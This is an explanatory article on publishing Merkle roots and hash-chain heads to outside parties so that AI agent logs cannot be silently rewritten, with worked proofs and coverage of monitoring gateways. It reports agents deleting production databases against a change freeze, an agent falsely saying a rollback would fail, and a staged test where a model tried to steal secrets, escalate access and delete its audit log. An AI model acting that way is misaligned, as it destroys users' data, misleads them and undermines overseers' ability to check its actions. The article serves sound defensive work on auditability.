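# External anchoring of AI agent logs: publishing Merkle roots so that an operator cannot rewrite history

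## How an operator can rewrite an agent's log

External anchoring is a technique for checking the logs that organisations keep of their AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands, querying databases or sending messages, and carries them out through software tools. The organisation that runs the agent, the operator, usually also keeps the log and can edit it. Under external anchoring, the operator regularly sends a short fingerprint of the log to an outside party. A verifier (an auditor, regulator, customer or court that checks the log without trusting the operator) can then compare the log with fingerprints that the operator cannot change.

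The technique matters most when an agent has done damage and two parties disagree about how. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, Fortune (2025) reported. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze on all changes was in force, and SaaStr later wrote that its instructions to the agent had included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand.

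Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, so the two sides agreed on the main fact, and Fortune reported no dispute over logs. If they had disagreed, Replit might have claimed that Lemkin approved the command, and the record of approvals would have settled the matter. But if the only copy of that record was on Replit's servers, Lemkin would have had to rely on evidence controlled by the company he was accusing.

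Whoever keeps an agent's log can have legal or financial reasons to want it to show a particular version of events. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a US Senate bill of October 2026 that would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. It also describes a large AI provider whose contract terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

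Sometimes an outsider has a partial record of what an agent did. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor made a single call to the cloud provider Railway that deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder contacted lawyers, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Railway received the call, so it presumably has its own record of it. But a cloud provider sees only the request that reaches it, and would not normally know what the customer had told the agent or whether anyone had approved the deletion.

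### What the log holds and who can alter it

An agent log is a list of entries, usually one for each action. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current systems typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Some recorders also log approvals and access to data. One of them is halo-record, a small open-source package by Brian Kuan, described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. It stores a hash and a redacted summary of a call's arguments instead of the raw arguments, to keep passwords and personal data out of the log.

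The operator's administrators can alter the log because they run the database that holds it. An intruder who steals an administrator's credentials can do the same. The agent can also alter the log if it has permission to write where the log is stored. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted a developer's files at that speed. A log on the same disk could have been deleted too.

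*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway, a program on a separate machine that allows or refuses each tool call before it takes effect and logs the decision. In a live test with four cases, a model tried to read secrets, escalate its access to the command line, send data out through a web tool and delete the audit log. The gateway refused all four attempts. The test was staged, so it does not measure how often agents go after their own logs in ordinary use, but it shows that a model will try. The agent holds no credentials for the gateway's machine, which protects the log well against a misbehaving agent but not against the people who administer the gateway.

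### Hash, chain, root and signature

The usual protection for a log starts with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the function that aiAuthZ uses, gives 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole disk. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so a matching hash is, for practical purposes, proof of matching data.

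Take an invented log of four entries, loosely modelled on Lemkin's case. Each entry has a sequence number, counted from 0.

| Sequence number | Original entry | Original hash | Rewritten entry | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14:02, customer orders a freeze: no changes without approval | h0 | unchanged | h0 |
| 1 | 14:09, agent queries the customer table; result: no rows | h1 | unchanged | h1 |
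| 2 | 14:10, agent deletes the table; approval: none | h2 | 14:10, agent deletes the table; approval: customer | h2′ |
| 3 | 14:12, agent tells the customer that a rollback will not work | h3 | same text, but with h2′ in place of h2 | h3′ |

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Write H for the hash function, e0 to e3 for the contents of the entries, and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Then:

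- h0 = H(e0)
- h1 = H(h0 ‖ e1)
- h2 = H(h1 ‖ e2)
- h3 = H(h2 ‖ e3)

The last hash, h3, the head of the chain, depends on every word in all four entries.

A Merkle root is another single hash that depends on the whole list, but the computation goes up a tree instead of along a line. The operator hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains:

- a = H(h0 ‖ h1)
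- b = H(h2 ‖ h3)
- R = H(a ‖ b)

R is the root. Real designs usually put one fixed byte in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. Ralph Merkle patented the construction in 1979. Unlike the head of a chain, the root lets someone check one entry with only a few other hashes instead of the full log. For example, h3 and a are enough to show that entry 2 lies under R. In a log of a million entries, checking one takes about twenty hashes.

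A digital signature ties such a root to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on R, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this root. It is not evidence of when they signed it, because a date inside the signed data comes from the signer's own clock. The signer could also have signed a different root.

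aiAuthZ authenticates its users' messages with something cheaper, a keyed tag (an HMAC), for which the maker and the checker share one secret key. Kodathala is frank about the cost. Since the gateway also holds each user's key, it could produce a valid tag itself, and the record therefore cannot convince an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. He suggests private keys for the users as an extension, and in the example that would help: if an approval needed the customer's own signature, the operator could not invent one for entry 2. The operator could still change the deletion into a harmless query, though, or alter the time or the result, because the customer signs none of those.

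### A clumsy edit and a thorough one

Suppose someone changes only "approval: none" to "approval: customer" in entry 2. A verifier recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets h2′, which doesn't match the stored h2. If the editor also replaces the stored h2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still contains the old h2. Deleting entry 2 leaves a gap in the sequence numbers. The checking routine in aiAuthZ recomputes the chain from its start and reports the first break it finds, labeling it as a wrong hash, a wrong predecessor or a missing sequence number.

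Some deletions should leave the chain intact, such as those that privacy law may require. In aiAuthZ, each entry's hash covers the decision and a digest of the content, while the content is stored encrypted alongside. An operator can therefore erase old personal data and the chain still verifies. The erasure routine also records the erasure as a new entry.

All of this works against a person who can change an entry but cannot, or does not bother to, change what follows it. The operator is not such a person. The operator has the software that builds the chain, write access to every row, and the private key. The thorough edit goes like this:

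1. Replace e2 with the false version, e2′.
2. Compute h2′ = H(h1 ‖ e2′) and store it.
3. Put h2′ into entry 3 in place of h2, and compute h3′ = H(h2′ ‖ e3).
4. Compute the new root: b′ = H(h2′ ‖ h3′), then R′ = H(a ‖ b′).
5. Sign R′, give the signature the old date, and delete the original log with its old root.

This rewrite takes four hashes and one signature. A verifier who receives the new log finds that every entry links to the one before, the sequence numbers have no gaps, the root matches the entries and the signature is valid. These checks all pass because each one compares something the operator wrote with something else the operator wrote. The operator has built a different but valid log without breaking the hash function or forging a signature. Length does not protect a log either, because rewriting a million entries takes about two million hashes, which an ordinary computer can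 compute in seconds.

An operator can replace the whole log, as the people who build these chains admit. Kodathala writes that anyone with enough privilege to rewrite the entire audit database will go unnoticed unless the operator has anchored the head of the chain externally. The gateway has a function that returns the current head so that an operator can deposit it elsewhere, a step he says the gateway "cannot perform for itself". Help Net Security describes the same weakness with the example of an operator who removes one embarrassing day, reseals the chain and is left with a consistent file.

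The hash chain is still useful. It detects accidental changes, as well as changes made by careless insiders or intruders with limited access. It also forces a dishonest operator to falsify the record deliberately and in full, which in a real company may also require finding the backups and relying on several employees to stay silent. These obstacles matter in practice, but an outside verifier cannot tell whether they prevented a rewrite.

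### Roots in write-once storage

Where the operator keeps the root therefore matters more than how it is computed. Quarry Systems' *Audit & guarantee tiers* documents agora, a tool that runs batches of work and exports an audit record of each run. The tool builds a hash chain, computes a Merkle root over it and can sign the root, but by default it stores the root in the same database as the log. The documentation acknowledges that someone who can rewrite the log there can also rewrite the root to match, and it labels such a record only "tamper-detecting".

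The stronger label, "tamper-evident", requires a root stored outside that database. For this, agora stores the root in Amazon's S3 storage service, using Object Lock in compliance mode. Nobody, including the account's most privileged user, can overwrite or delete the object until a retention period ends (3,650 days by default). The checking routine fetches this root and compares it with one it recomputes from the log. In the example, it would fetch R, compute R′ and report a mismatch. If the root is missing or any other check fails, the record reverts to the weaker label.

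The lock protects the root against an intruder or a rogue administrator who controls only the database, but it protects only partly against the operator, who rents the storage. The operator cannot erase R but can write R′ to a second locked object and direct the verifier to that one. Amazon's record of when each object arrived would show that R′ was written later, but only to a verifier who can see that record and a full list of the objects, and the operator decides who gets access to the account. Quarry Systems describes the result as an immutable object "in your own (or your customer's) AWS account". If the account is the customer's, the same lock puts the root beyond the operator's control. The documentation also reserves a third tier, in which an outside organisation would hold the root, but agora does not yet implement it.

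### What the law asks

European law requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but its main article on the subject does not specify how to protect them. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires these systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. For remote biometric identification, it adds a minimum list, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not mention tamper evidence, hashes or outside custody. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them, which leaves the record with a party that a verifier may have reason to doubt. Under the dates as amended in 2026, Article 12 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. A general coding agent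 like Replit's may well fall under neither. Vendors still sell cryptography as the answer to the Act. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, offers hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures. These tools may help an operator show good record-keeping, but Article 12 does not require them. Kuan told Help Net Security that a private standard, AIUC-1, now requires tamper-evident logging, though he has an interest in the matter because he plans to fund his work by selling a witness service.

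### The remedy

At regular intervals, the operator sends the current Merkle root and the number of log entries it covers to a party outside the operator's control. That party records both with a date, and this dated record is called an anchor. If the operator later rewrites an entry that the anchor covers, the root that a verifier recomputes from the altered log will not match the root in the anchor.

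## Checking a log against its earlier roots

To find out whether an operator has rewritten a log, a verifier rebuilds the old roots from the entries that exist today and compares them with the anchors. The check has five steps:

1. Fetch all the anchors for the log from the outside party, never from the operator, and sort them by log size.
2. Obtain the log from the operator as it stands today, and check that the sequence numbers run from 0 without a gap.
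3. For each anchor of size n, recompute the root over entries 0 to n − 1.
4. Compare the recomputed root with the root in the anchor.
5. Report the smallest size that fails and the largest matching size below it.

If the root at size m matches but the root at the next anchored size, n, does not, the earliest changed entry has a sequence number from m to n − 1.

The anchors have to come from the outside party, because an operator that has rewritten the log can compute new roots, give them any dates it likes, and present them as the anchors. It can also supply the genuine list with the anchors that would expose the rewrite removed. The log itself can come from anyone, including the operator, because a false copy will not reproduce the anchored roots.

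The technique owes most to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), which assumes an untrusted log keeper that publishes a new signed commitment to the whole log after each entry. An auditor needs to tell whether two of these commitments contradict each other, and in earlier designs that meant reading every entry between them. Crosby and Wallach used a Merkle tree from which the keeper can reconstruct the root at any earlier size, so the auditor needs only a few hashes. They also stressed that somebody has to carry out the audits, because a keeper that knows nobody will check a commitment can change the entries behind it without risk.

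### The shape of the tree

A verifier reproduces the operator's root only if both of them pair up the hashes in the same way. Four entries form two pairs, but three or six entries leave a choice. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, settle it with a precise definition. Their document, also known as RFC 9162, specifies public logs of website certificates, though they note that the mechanism would work for any binary data. The rule is as follows:

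- For a single entry e, the root is H(00 ‖ e), where 00 is one byte with the value zero.
- For n entries, let k be the largest power of two that is smaller than n. Apply this same rule to the first k entries and to the remaining n − k. The root of the whole list is H(01 ‖ left root ‖ right root), where 01 is one byte with the value one.

Six entries therefore split into four and two, and eight entries into four and four. The length of the left part is always a power of two. Once such a block is full, its hash stays the same however long the log grows, so the trees under an early root and a late root share many hashes. The tree that Crosby and Wallach proposed is almost identical, but it fills the empty places in an incomplete tree with a placeholder.

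The two prefixes stop one list of entries from passing for another. Suppose a four-entry tree without them has a = H(h0 ‖ h1), b = H(h2 ‖ h3) and R = H(a ‖ b). Somebody could build a log of two 64-byte entries, h0 ‖ h1 and h2 ‖ h3. Those entries hash to a and b, so the root is again R. The two-entry log would read as gibberish, but a program that compares only roots would accept it. With the prefixes, the same 64 bytes give one hash as an entry and an unrelated hash as a pair. The log size in the anchor is a further safeguard, since the verifier can use it to check that the log has four entries.

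*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies this kind of tree to AI agents. Its program, PunkGo, runs on the user's own computer and adds every agent action it commits to the tree as an entry. PunkGo does not yet protect against someone with full control of the computer. Zhang leaves that to secure hardware and external anchoring, and PunkGo has neither so far.

### Eight entries, three anchors

Take a log of eight entries, e0 to e7, and suppose that the operator anchored it when it held three, six and eight entries. Write L0 for the hash of e0 with its prefix, H(00 ‖ e0), and so on up to L7. Write N(x, y) for the hash of a pair with its prefix, H(01 ‖ x ‖ y). The full blocks are:

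- T01 = N(L0, L1)
- T23 = N(L2, L3)
- T45 = N(L4, L5)
- T67 = N(L6, L7)
- T03 = N(T01, T23), which covers e0 to e3
- T47 = N(T45, T67), which covers e4 to e7

The three roots follow from the splitting rule:

- R3 = N(T01, L2)
- R6 = N(T03, T45)
- R8 = N(T03, T47)

Readers can try this with real numbers from *ct_log_verifier_unittest.cc*, a test file in Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Chrome. It contains SHA-256 values for a sample tree of eight entries. The table gives the first eight of each value's 64 digits.

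| Hash | Entries covered | Value begins |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | e2 | 0298d122 |
| L3 | e3 | 07506a85 |
| L5 | e5 | 4271a26b |
| T01 | e0 to e1 | fac54203 |
| T23 | e2 to e3 | 5f083f0a |
| T45 | e4 to e5 | 0ebc5d34 |
| T67 | e6 to e7 | ca854ea1 |
| T03 | e0 to e3 | d37ee418 |
| T47 | e4 to e7 | 6b47aaf2 |
| R3 | e0 to e2 | aeb6bcfe |
| R6 | e0 to e5 | 76e67dad |
| R8 | e0 to e7 | 5dc9da79 |

The outside party holds only the last three values, with their sizes and dates.

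### What the check finds

If the operator now tampers with the log and rebuilds every hash, the log will be internally valid again. The result of checking it against its earlier roots depends on what the operator changed.

| What the operator did | Size 3 | Size 6 | Size 8 | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered e4 | match | mismatch | mismatch | the earliest change lies in entries 3 to 5 |
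| Replaced the whole log | mismatch | mismatch | mismatch | the earliest change lies in entries 0 to 2 |
| Cut off e7 | match | match | impossible to rebuild | at least one entry is missing |
| Altered e7, with no anchor at size 8 | match | match | no anchor | nothing |

In the first case, e4 might record a deletion that nobody approved, and the operator edits it to add an approval. This changes L4, T45, T47 and the roots at sizes 6 and 8. R3 stays the same because it depends only on e0, e1 and e2. The match at size 3 shows that those three entries are unchanged, and the mismatch at size 6 shows that at least one of the first six has changed, so the earliest change must be in e3, e4 or e5. The verifier cannot tell which of the three it was, or whether e6 and e7 are genuine, since the root at size 8 would fail in any case. The date of the anchor at size 6 also limits when the edit took place,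 because the outside party had received the original root by then. More frequent anchors would narrow the range of possible entries, and an anchor after every entry would identify e4 exactly.

If the operator replaces the whole log, the roots fail to match at every size. Changing only e0 gives the same result, because every root depends on the first entry. If the replacement log keeps the original e0, e1 and e2, the root at size 3 still matches and the result looks like the first case.

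If the operator deletes e7, the last entry, ordinary chain checks find nothing wrong, because the remaining seven entries link correctly and no sequence number is missing between them. The anchor exposes the deletion because it records that the log once held eight entries. The verifier's software must therefore reject any log with fewer entries than an anchor records. If it skipped anchors larger than the current log, it would accept this one. The operator could add a new e7, but then the root at size 8 would not match the anchored root.

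In the last case, e6 and e7 are the unanchored tail, the entries written since the last anchor. The operator can change them freely. If it then anchors the log at size 8, that anchor covers the false e7, and every later check will pass.

Editing an old entry between two anchors produces a different pattern. Suppose the operator changes e1 after anchoring size 3 but before anchoring size 6. The anchors at sizes 6 and 8 then cover the false version and match the log, and only the anchor at size 3 fails to match. A verifier who checked only the latest anchor would miss the edit, so the procedure checks every anchor.

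### Every old root in one pass

A verifier can check all the anchors by reading the log once, even though a busy log may have thousands of them. Laurie and colleagues give an algorithm that goes through the entries in order and keeps a short list of block hashes. The verifier adds each entry's hash to the end of the list. Whenever the last two hashes on the list cover blocks of the same length, the verifier replaces them with the hash of the pair. To get the root at any point, it copies the list and combines the hashes in the copy from the right until one remains.

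| After reading | List of block hashes | Root, where there is an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| e0 | L0 | |
| e1 | T01 | |
| e2 | T01, L2 | R3 = N(T01, L2) |
| e3 | T03 | |
| e4 | T03, L4 | |
| e5 | T03, T45 | R6 = N(T03, T45) |
| e6 | T03, T45, L6 | |
| e7 | R8 | R8 |

For a log of a million entries, the pass takes just under two million hashes, one for each entry and one for each pair of hashes combined. The list never grows beyond about twenty hashes, so the log does not have to fit in memory. Each anchor adds fewer than twenty hashes to the work. Hourly anchors for a year, 8,760 of them, add under 180,000 hashes, less than a tenth of the total.

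The reference Merkle tree implementation in transparency-dev's *package testonly*, intended for use in tests, already includes a function that returns the root at any earlier size.

### Proving that one entry is under a root

A full check requires every entry, and an operator may have good reasons not to share them all. Agent logs can contain customers' data, and a customer in a dispute has no right to see what the agent did for others. An inclusion proof lets the customer check one entry without seeing the rest. It consists of the other hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry.

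Suppose the customer wants to check e4 against R8. The operator sends e4 together with L5, T67 and T03. The customer hashes e4 to get L4 and then computes:

1. T45 = N(L4, L5)
2. T47 = N(T45, T67)
3. R8 = N(T03, T47)

If the last result equals the anchored root, R8, then the log contains e4 exactly as written. The calculation also confirms e4's position, because the sequence number and the log size determine whether each hash from the proof goes on the left or the right, and the wrong order would give a different root. If the operator had altered e4, it could not feasibly find a list of hashes that leads to R8.

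An inclusion proof grows very slowly with the log. Zhang measured 448 bytes (fourteen 32-byte hashes) for a log of 10,000 entries, and a million entries need twenty hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof covers only the entry that the customer asked about, so even if e4 passes the check, e3 and e5 could still be false in the copy that the operator shows to someone else.

The other entries stay private as long as nobody can guess them. If an entry is short and predictable (such as "approval: none"), someone who receives its hash can hash likely wordings until one matches. An operator can prevent this by adding random bytes to each entry before hashing it.

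### Proving that one root extends another

A consistency proof shows that the log used to compute a later root begins with exactly the entries used to compute an earlier one. To check the proof, the verifier needs only the two roots and a short list of hashes from the operator, not the log entries.

To prove that R8 extends R3, the operator works down from the top of the larger tree:

- The eight entries split into e0 to e3 and e4 to e7. The older log had none of the right half, so the proof includes the hash of that block, T47.
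- The left half splits into e0 to e1 and e2 to e3. Both logs contain all of e0 to e1, so the proof includes the hash of that pair, T01.
- The older log ends in the middle of the pair e2 to e3. The proof therefore includes the hashes of the two entries separately, L2 and L3.

The proof is L2, L3, T01 and T47. From these four hashes the verifier rebuilds both roots:

- R3 = N(T01, L2), which gives aeb6bcfe…
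- T23 = N(L2, L3), which gives 5f083f0a…
- T03 = N(T01, T23), which gives d37ee418…
- R8 = N(T03, T47), which gives 5dc9da79…

The proof is convincing because T01 and L2 appear in both calculations. The operator cannot find any other two values that produce R3, since that would mean finding two inputs with the same hash. It must therefore use the genuine T01 and L2, which fix e0, e1 and e2, and the same values must also lead to R8. If the operator changed e1 between the anchors at sizes 3 and 6, the root at size 8 is computed from a different T01 than the root at size 3, and no single value works in both calculations. The operator then cannot produce a valid proof, and a verifier should treat a refusal to supply one as a failure.

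Checking each new root against the previous one lets an outsider audit a log without being allowed to read it. Each time a new root arrives, the outsider asks for a proof that it extends the previous one. Crosby and Wallach point out that an auditor can discard the older root after a successful check, because the newer one commits the operator to the same history. If the operator shows different logs to different outsiders, each log may pass its own checks, so the outsiders have to compare roots to detect the discrepancy.

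Consistency proofs would not catch the operator who altered e4 after anchoring all three sizes. The three anchored roots are still consistent with one another, and an operator who kept the original hashes can prove this while serving a false e4. To catch the change, someone has to hash the entries the operator serves, either checking all of them or checking selected ones with inclusion proofs. But if the operator adds new entries and computes the next root using the false e4, that root will not extend R8, and no consistency proof between the two will exist.

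For a log of n entries, a consistency proof contains at most log2(n) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. The maximum is four hashes for eight entries, as in the example, and 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a million entries. Full recomputation for a million entries would require nearly two million hash operations and a copy of all the entries, about a gigabyte if each entry takes a kilobyte. A year of daily consistency proofs for a million-entry log would take up less than 250 kilobytes.

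Checking every root takes so little work that a verifier has little reason to check only a sample. Crosby and Wallach allow for random audits and observe that these are almost certain to catch an operator who tampers regularly. If auditors check one commitment in ten at random, an operator who contradicts fifty of them has about a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping detection. But an operator trying to hide one bad day needs to tamper only once, and then has a 90 per cent chance of escaping.

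The program that checks a consistency proof has to be strict. Chromium's tests take a valid proof and then swap the two roots, give a wrong log size, or change, remove or add a hash, and the program has to reject every variant. It also has to reject an empty proof between two non-empty versions of a log that differ in size, because otherwise an operator could rewrite earlier entries and still pass the check by sending an empty proof.

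### The same check on a hash chain

Many agent logs use a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree. The five-step procedure works on these too, with the head of the chain in place of the root. In a log of size n, the head is the hash of entry n − 1. The operator sends that hash and the size to the outside party. Later, the verifier recomputes the chain from the start and compares the hash at each anchored size with the anchored value. In the eight-entry example, the anchors would hold h2, h5 and h7. Altering e4 would change h5 and h7 but not h2, so the verifier would reach the same conclusion as with the tree.

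waxseal, an open-source Python library that keeps hash-chained logs of agents' actions, has a command that prints the latest sequence number and hash for this purpose. Its documentation recommends anchoring them externally. The IETF's *AIVS* (2026), an Internet-Draft with a format for agent logs, instead defines one hash over all the row hashes of a session. If an operator anchored only that value, a verifier could learn that something in the session had changed, but not where.

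A full check takes less hashing with the chain than with the tree, since the chain needs one hash per entry instead of nearly two. But the chain has no short proofs. To show that h7 extends h2, the operator must supply everything from e3 to e7, because each hash depends on the one before it, so the proof grows in proportion to the number of entries in between. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison on a log of 80 million events, the tree proved that a randomly chosen event was in the log with about 3 kilobytes, whereas a chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing, so building the tree is unlikely to slow an agent down.

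A chain is enough for an auditor who receives the whole log. The tree is worth the extra work when customers should see only their own entries, or when an outsider should see none. Some systems combine the two by chaining batches of entries.

### False alarms

A mismatch shows that the bytes have changed since the operator computed the root. That can happen without any dishonesty, because software often stores a record in one form and writes it out in another. Here is the same action in JSON, a common text format for records:

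- {"tool":"bash","exit_code":0}
- {"exit_code": 0, "tool": "bash"}

Both lines have the same meaning, but their field order and spacing differ, so their hashes are unrelated. A database that reorders fields, or a library update that writes 0 as 0.0, could make every root fail verification. The verifier would see the same pattern if the operator had replaced the whole log.

The usual solution is canonical serialisation, a fixed rule that turns each record into exactly one string of bytes. Such a rule might put the fields in alphabetical order, leave out optional spaces and allow only one way of writing each number. Zhang's program hashes each entry in a canonical form. Vyrox's *Audit chain specification* describes a log format that the company writes from both Python and Rust. The company says the two versions agree byte for byte, so one checking program can read both. Alternatively, an operator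 can store the exact bytes it hashed and give those to the verifier.

Changes to the record format cause problems even when each format is canonical. The documentation of waxseal describes two incidents that shaped the library. In one, a production system began to include more fields in its hashes without marking which entries followed the old rule. The software then applied the new rule to every entry, so all the historical ones failed. The other involved beads, a memory tool for agents, which in August 2026 released a change to its database format by mistake. When users went back to the earlier version, it would not run because the database was at format 65 and that version supported only formats up to 53. Users could get around the error only by turning off the safety check.

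waxseal deals with this by hashing only a small header for each entry, with fixed fields such as the sequence number, the time and the hash of the content. The content itself can take any form. The header also names the version of the header format, so the software can check an old entry by its old rule. If the software does not recognise the version, it reports the entry as "unverifiable", which is a separate result from tampering.

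The distinction prevents needless accusations, but a verifier should not count an unverifiable entry as a pass. Because waxseal checks an entry's format before its hash, someone who rewrote e4, kept its stored hash and labelled it with an unknown format would seem to get the milder verdict. The verifier should ask the operator for the missing format description and run the check again.

Removing sensitive data after anchoring can also make the check fail. If an operator blacks out a password in e4, the roots at sizes 6 and 8 will no longer match, just as after a dishonest edit. waxseal removes secrets before it hashes an entry, so it never has to change the record afterward. For data that the operator may have to erase later, aiAuthZ's method of hashing only a digest of the content avoids this failure.

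A verifier can ask an operator who blames a mismatch on formatting to prove it. If the explanation is true, the original records, written out under the old formatting rule, will reproduce the anchored root exactly. The operator cannot feasibly invent other bytes that do so. If the operator cannot produce the original bytes, the mismatch remains unexplained, and the verifier cannot tell an honest formatting error from a rewrite.

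## What a matching root proves and what it leaves open

Suppose an outside party recorded the root R for a log of n entries at time t. If the first n entries of today's log hash to R, the verifier can conclude only that those entries existed, in that order, by time t and have not changed since.

A matching root shows that someone had these entries, byte for byte, by time t. The outside party recorded R at that time, and nobody can feasibly compute R from any other list of entries. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) calls this an existence and integrity proof, but warns that it does not automatically establish who wrote a record, whether they had the authority to write it, or whether it is true.

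The conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- **The hash function is sound.** If the operator could find two logs with the same root, it could anchor one and show the other. Brömme uses SHA-512 in his examples as a cautious choice for records that have to last, but notes that NIST, the US standards institute, still approves SHA-256. If a function starts to weaken, the operator can anchor the old log again under a stronger one, as long as it does so before anyone can find two logs with the same root.
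- **The date is honest.** An outside party that colludes with the operator could record a new root under an old date. The date must also be the time of recording, not the time when the operator sent the root. For a blockchain, Brömme takes the moment when the chain has verifiably and finally included the hash.
- **The verifier obtained the anchor independently of the operator.** As Help Net Security points out, a witness that the operator runs proves integrity to the operator and nothing to its customer.

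A log can be misleading even when all three hold, because hashing starts only after capture, the step where software turns an action into a log entry. The operator controls that software and also decides how many logs to anchor, when to anchor them, and whether to hand over the entries.

### False entries

Suppose the agent deletes a table without approval and the operator's software immediately writes "approval: customer". The next anchor covers the false entry, so every later check will pass. An intruder can do the same. Brömme describes a compromised logging system that suppresses a real message and anchors a harmless substitute. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept a similar limit for a system that logs and anchors agents' actions. Once someone fully controls the machine, nobody can rely on the new entries, though entries anchored before the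 break-in stay protected.

To check whether an entry is true, a verifier needs a record that someone else wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Its detailed policy requires an authorisation server to issue a permission covering each external email with an attachment, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the authorisation server has no permission that covers it. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false, even if someone did click "confirm".

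The agent writes only one of those three logs, so the comparison works well against a misbehaving agent. It is weaker against the operator, which owns both the mail gateway and the authorisation server and could therefore falsify all three logs.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) therefore relies on the services that the agent calls to keep evidence of each call. In the paper's protocol, Sello, the service uses its own key to sign a receipt containing the time, the outcome, and hashes of what the agent sent and received. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the customer, the person or firm the agent works for, can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The customer can later hash the request recorded in the operator's log and check whether the result matches the hash in the receipt. The operator cannot forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's key.

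A receipt is good evidence of the request a service received, but the service normally doesn't know whether a person approved it. A service could also collude with the operator, and Sello needs at least one honest service to detect anything. Figuera concedes that services have no reason to issue receipts today.

### Attested capture and TRACE

Another way to deal with false entries is to run the recording software where the operator cannot interfere with it. Some recent processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts and shields from whoever administers the machine. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running there. A verifier checks the signature against the chipmaker's published keys.

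TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for records made this way. OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protected computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. They introduced it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance of the specification.

The reference software is a gateway called cMCP. It sits between an agent and its tools, which the agent calls through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the software's documentation, describes the process:

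1. When the gateway starts, it puts a hash of its policy into the chip's attestation, so the operator cannot later claim that other rules were in force.
2. The agent sends every tool call to the gateway instead of directly to the tool.
3. The gateway allows the call, denies it or removes part of it, and adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
4. At the end of the session, the gateway issues a signed TRACE record.

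The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) identifies the model, hardware, code and policy, and shows whether the gateway was enforcing that policy. It also contains the number of tool calls and a hash of the list of calls. If the operator later changes or removes a call, the list will no longer match the hash.

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, told Infosecurity Magazine that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". His colleague Imran Siddique makes a smaller claim in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026), writing that a record currently covers which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call and which policy the gateway had loaded. It does not yet cover the tool's response, and it cannot show that the policy was good. If an approval comes from a screen outside the protected area, the gateway cannot verify that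 a person gave it.

Siddique also says that the protection assumes an attacker without physical access to the machine. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully patched systems based on AMD's and Intel's protected environments. This is a serious weakness when the operator is the suspect, because the operator may own the machine and could sign false records with an extracted key. Renting the machine from a cloud provider removes the operator's physical access, but the verifier then has to trust the provider.

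Attested capture also needs anchoring. By default the gateway issues one record per session, so an operator could discard the record of a bad session. The sample record includes a count of calls but no sequence number for the session. It does have a field for an entry in a public registry, which would help if the operator had to register every session. In July 2026, Siddique described the gateway as a developer preview and its public anchoring as still in progress. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in TRACE's first ten weeks, but that is weak evidence of how many operators use it with the required hardware, because the gateway also runs without that hardware.

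### Omitted entries

An action that the software never captures leaves no gap in the numbering, because the software numbers entries as it writes them. In the earlier log of four entries, entry 2 is the deletion. If the recorder had been off during the deletion, the agent's next action would have become entry 2. The log would have three entries, numbered 0 to 2, and its roots would always match its anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder for this reason.

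*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for groups of agents, numbers entries closer to where the agents act. Separate recorders monitor five channels: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and tasks delegated between agents. Each recorder numbers and chains the entries in its own channel, so a deleted tool call leaves a gap. The operator cannot easily renumber the remaining entries because the recorders keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment. However, an action through an unmonitored channel leaves no gap, and an operator could give its agent such a channel.

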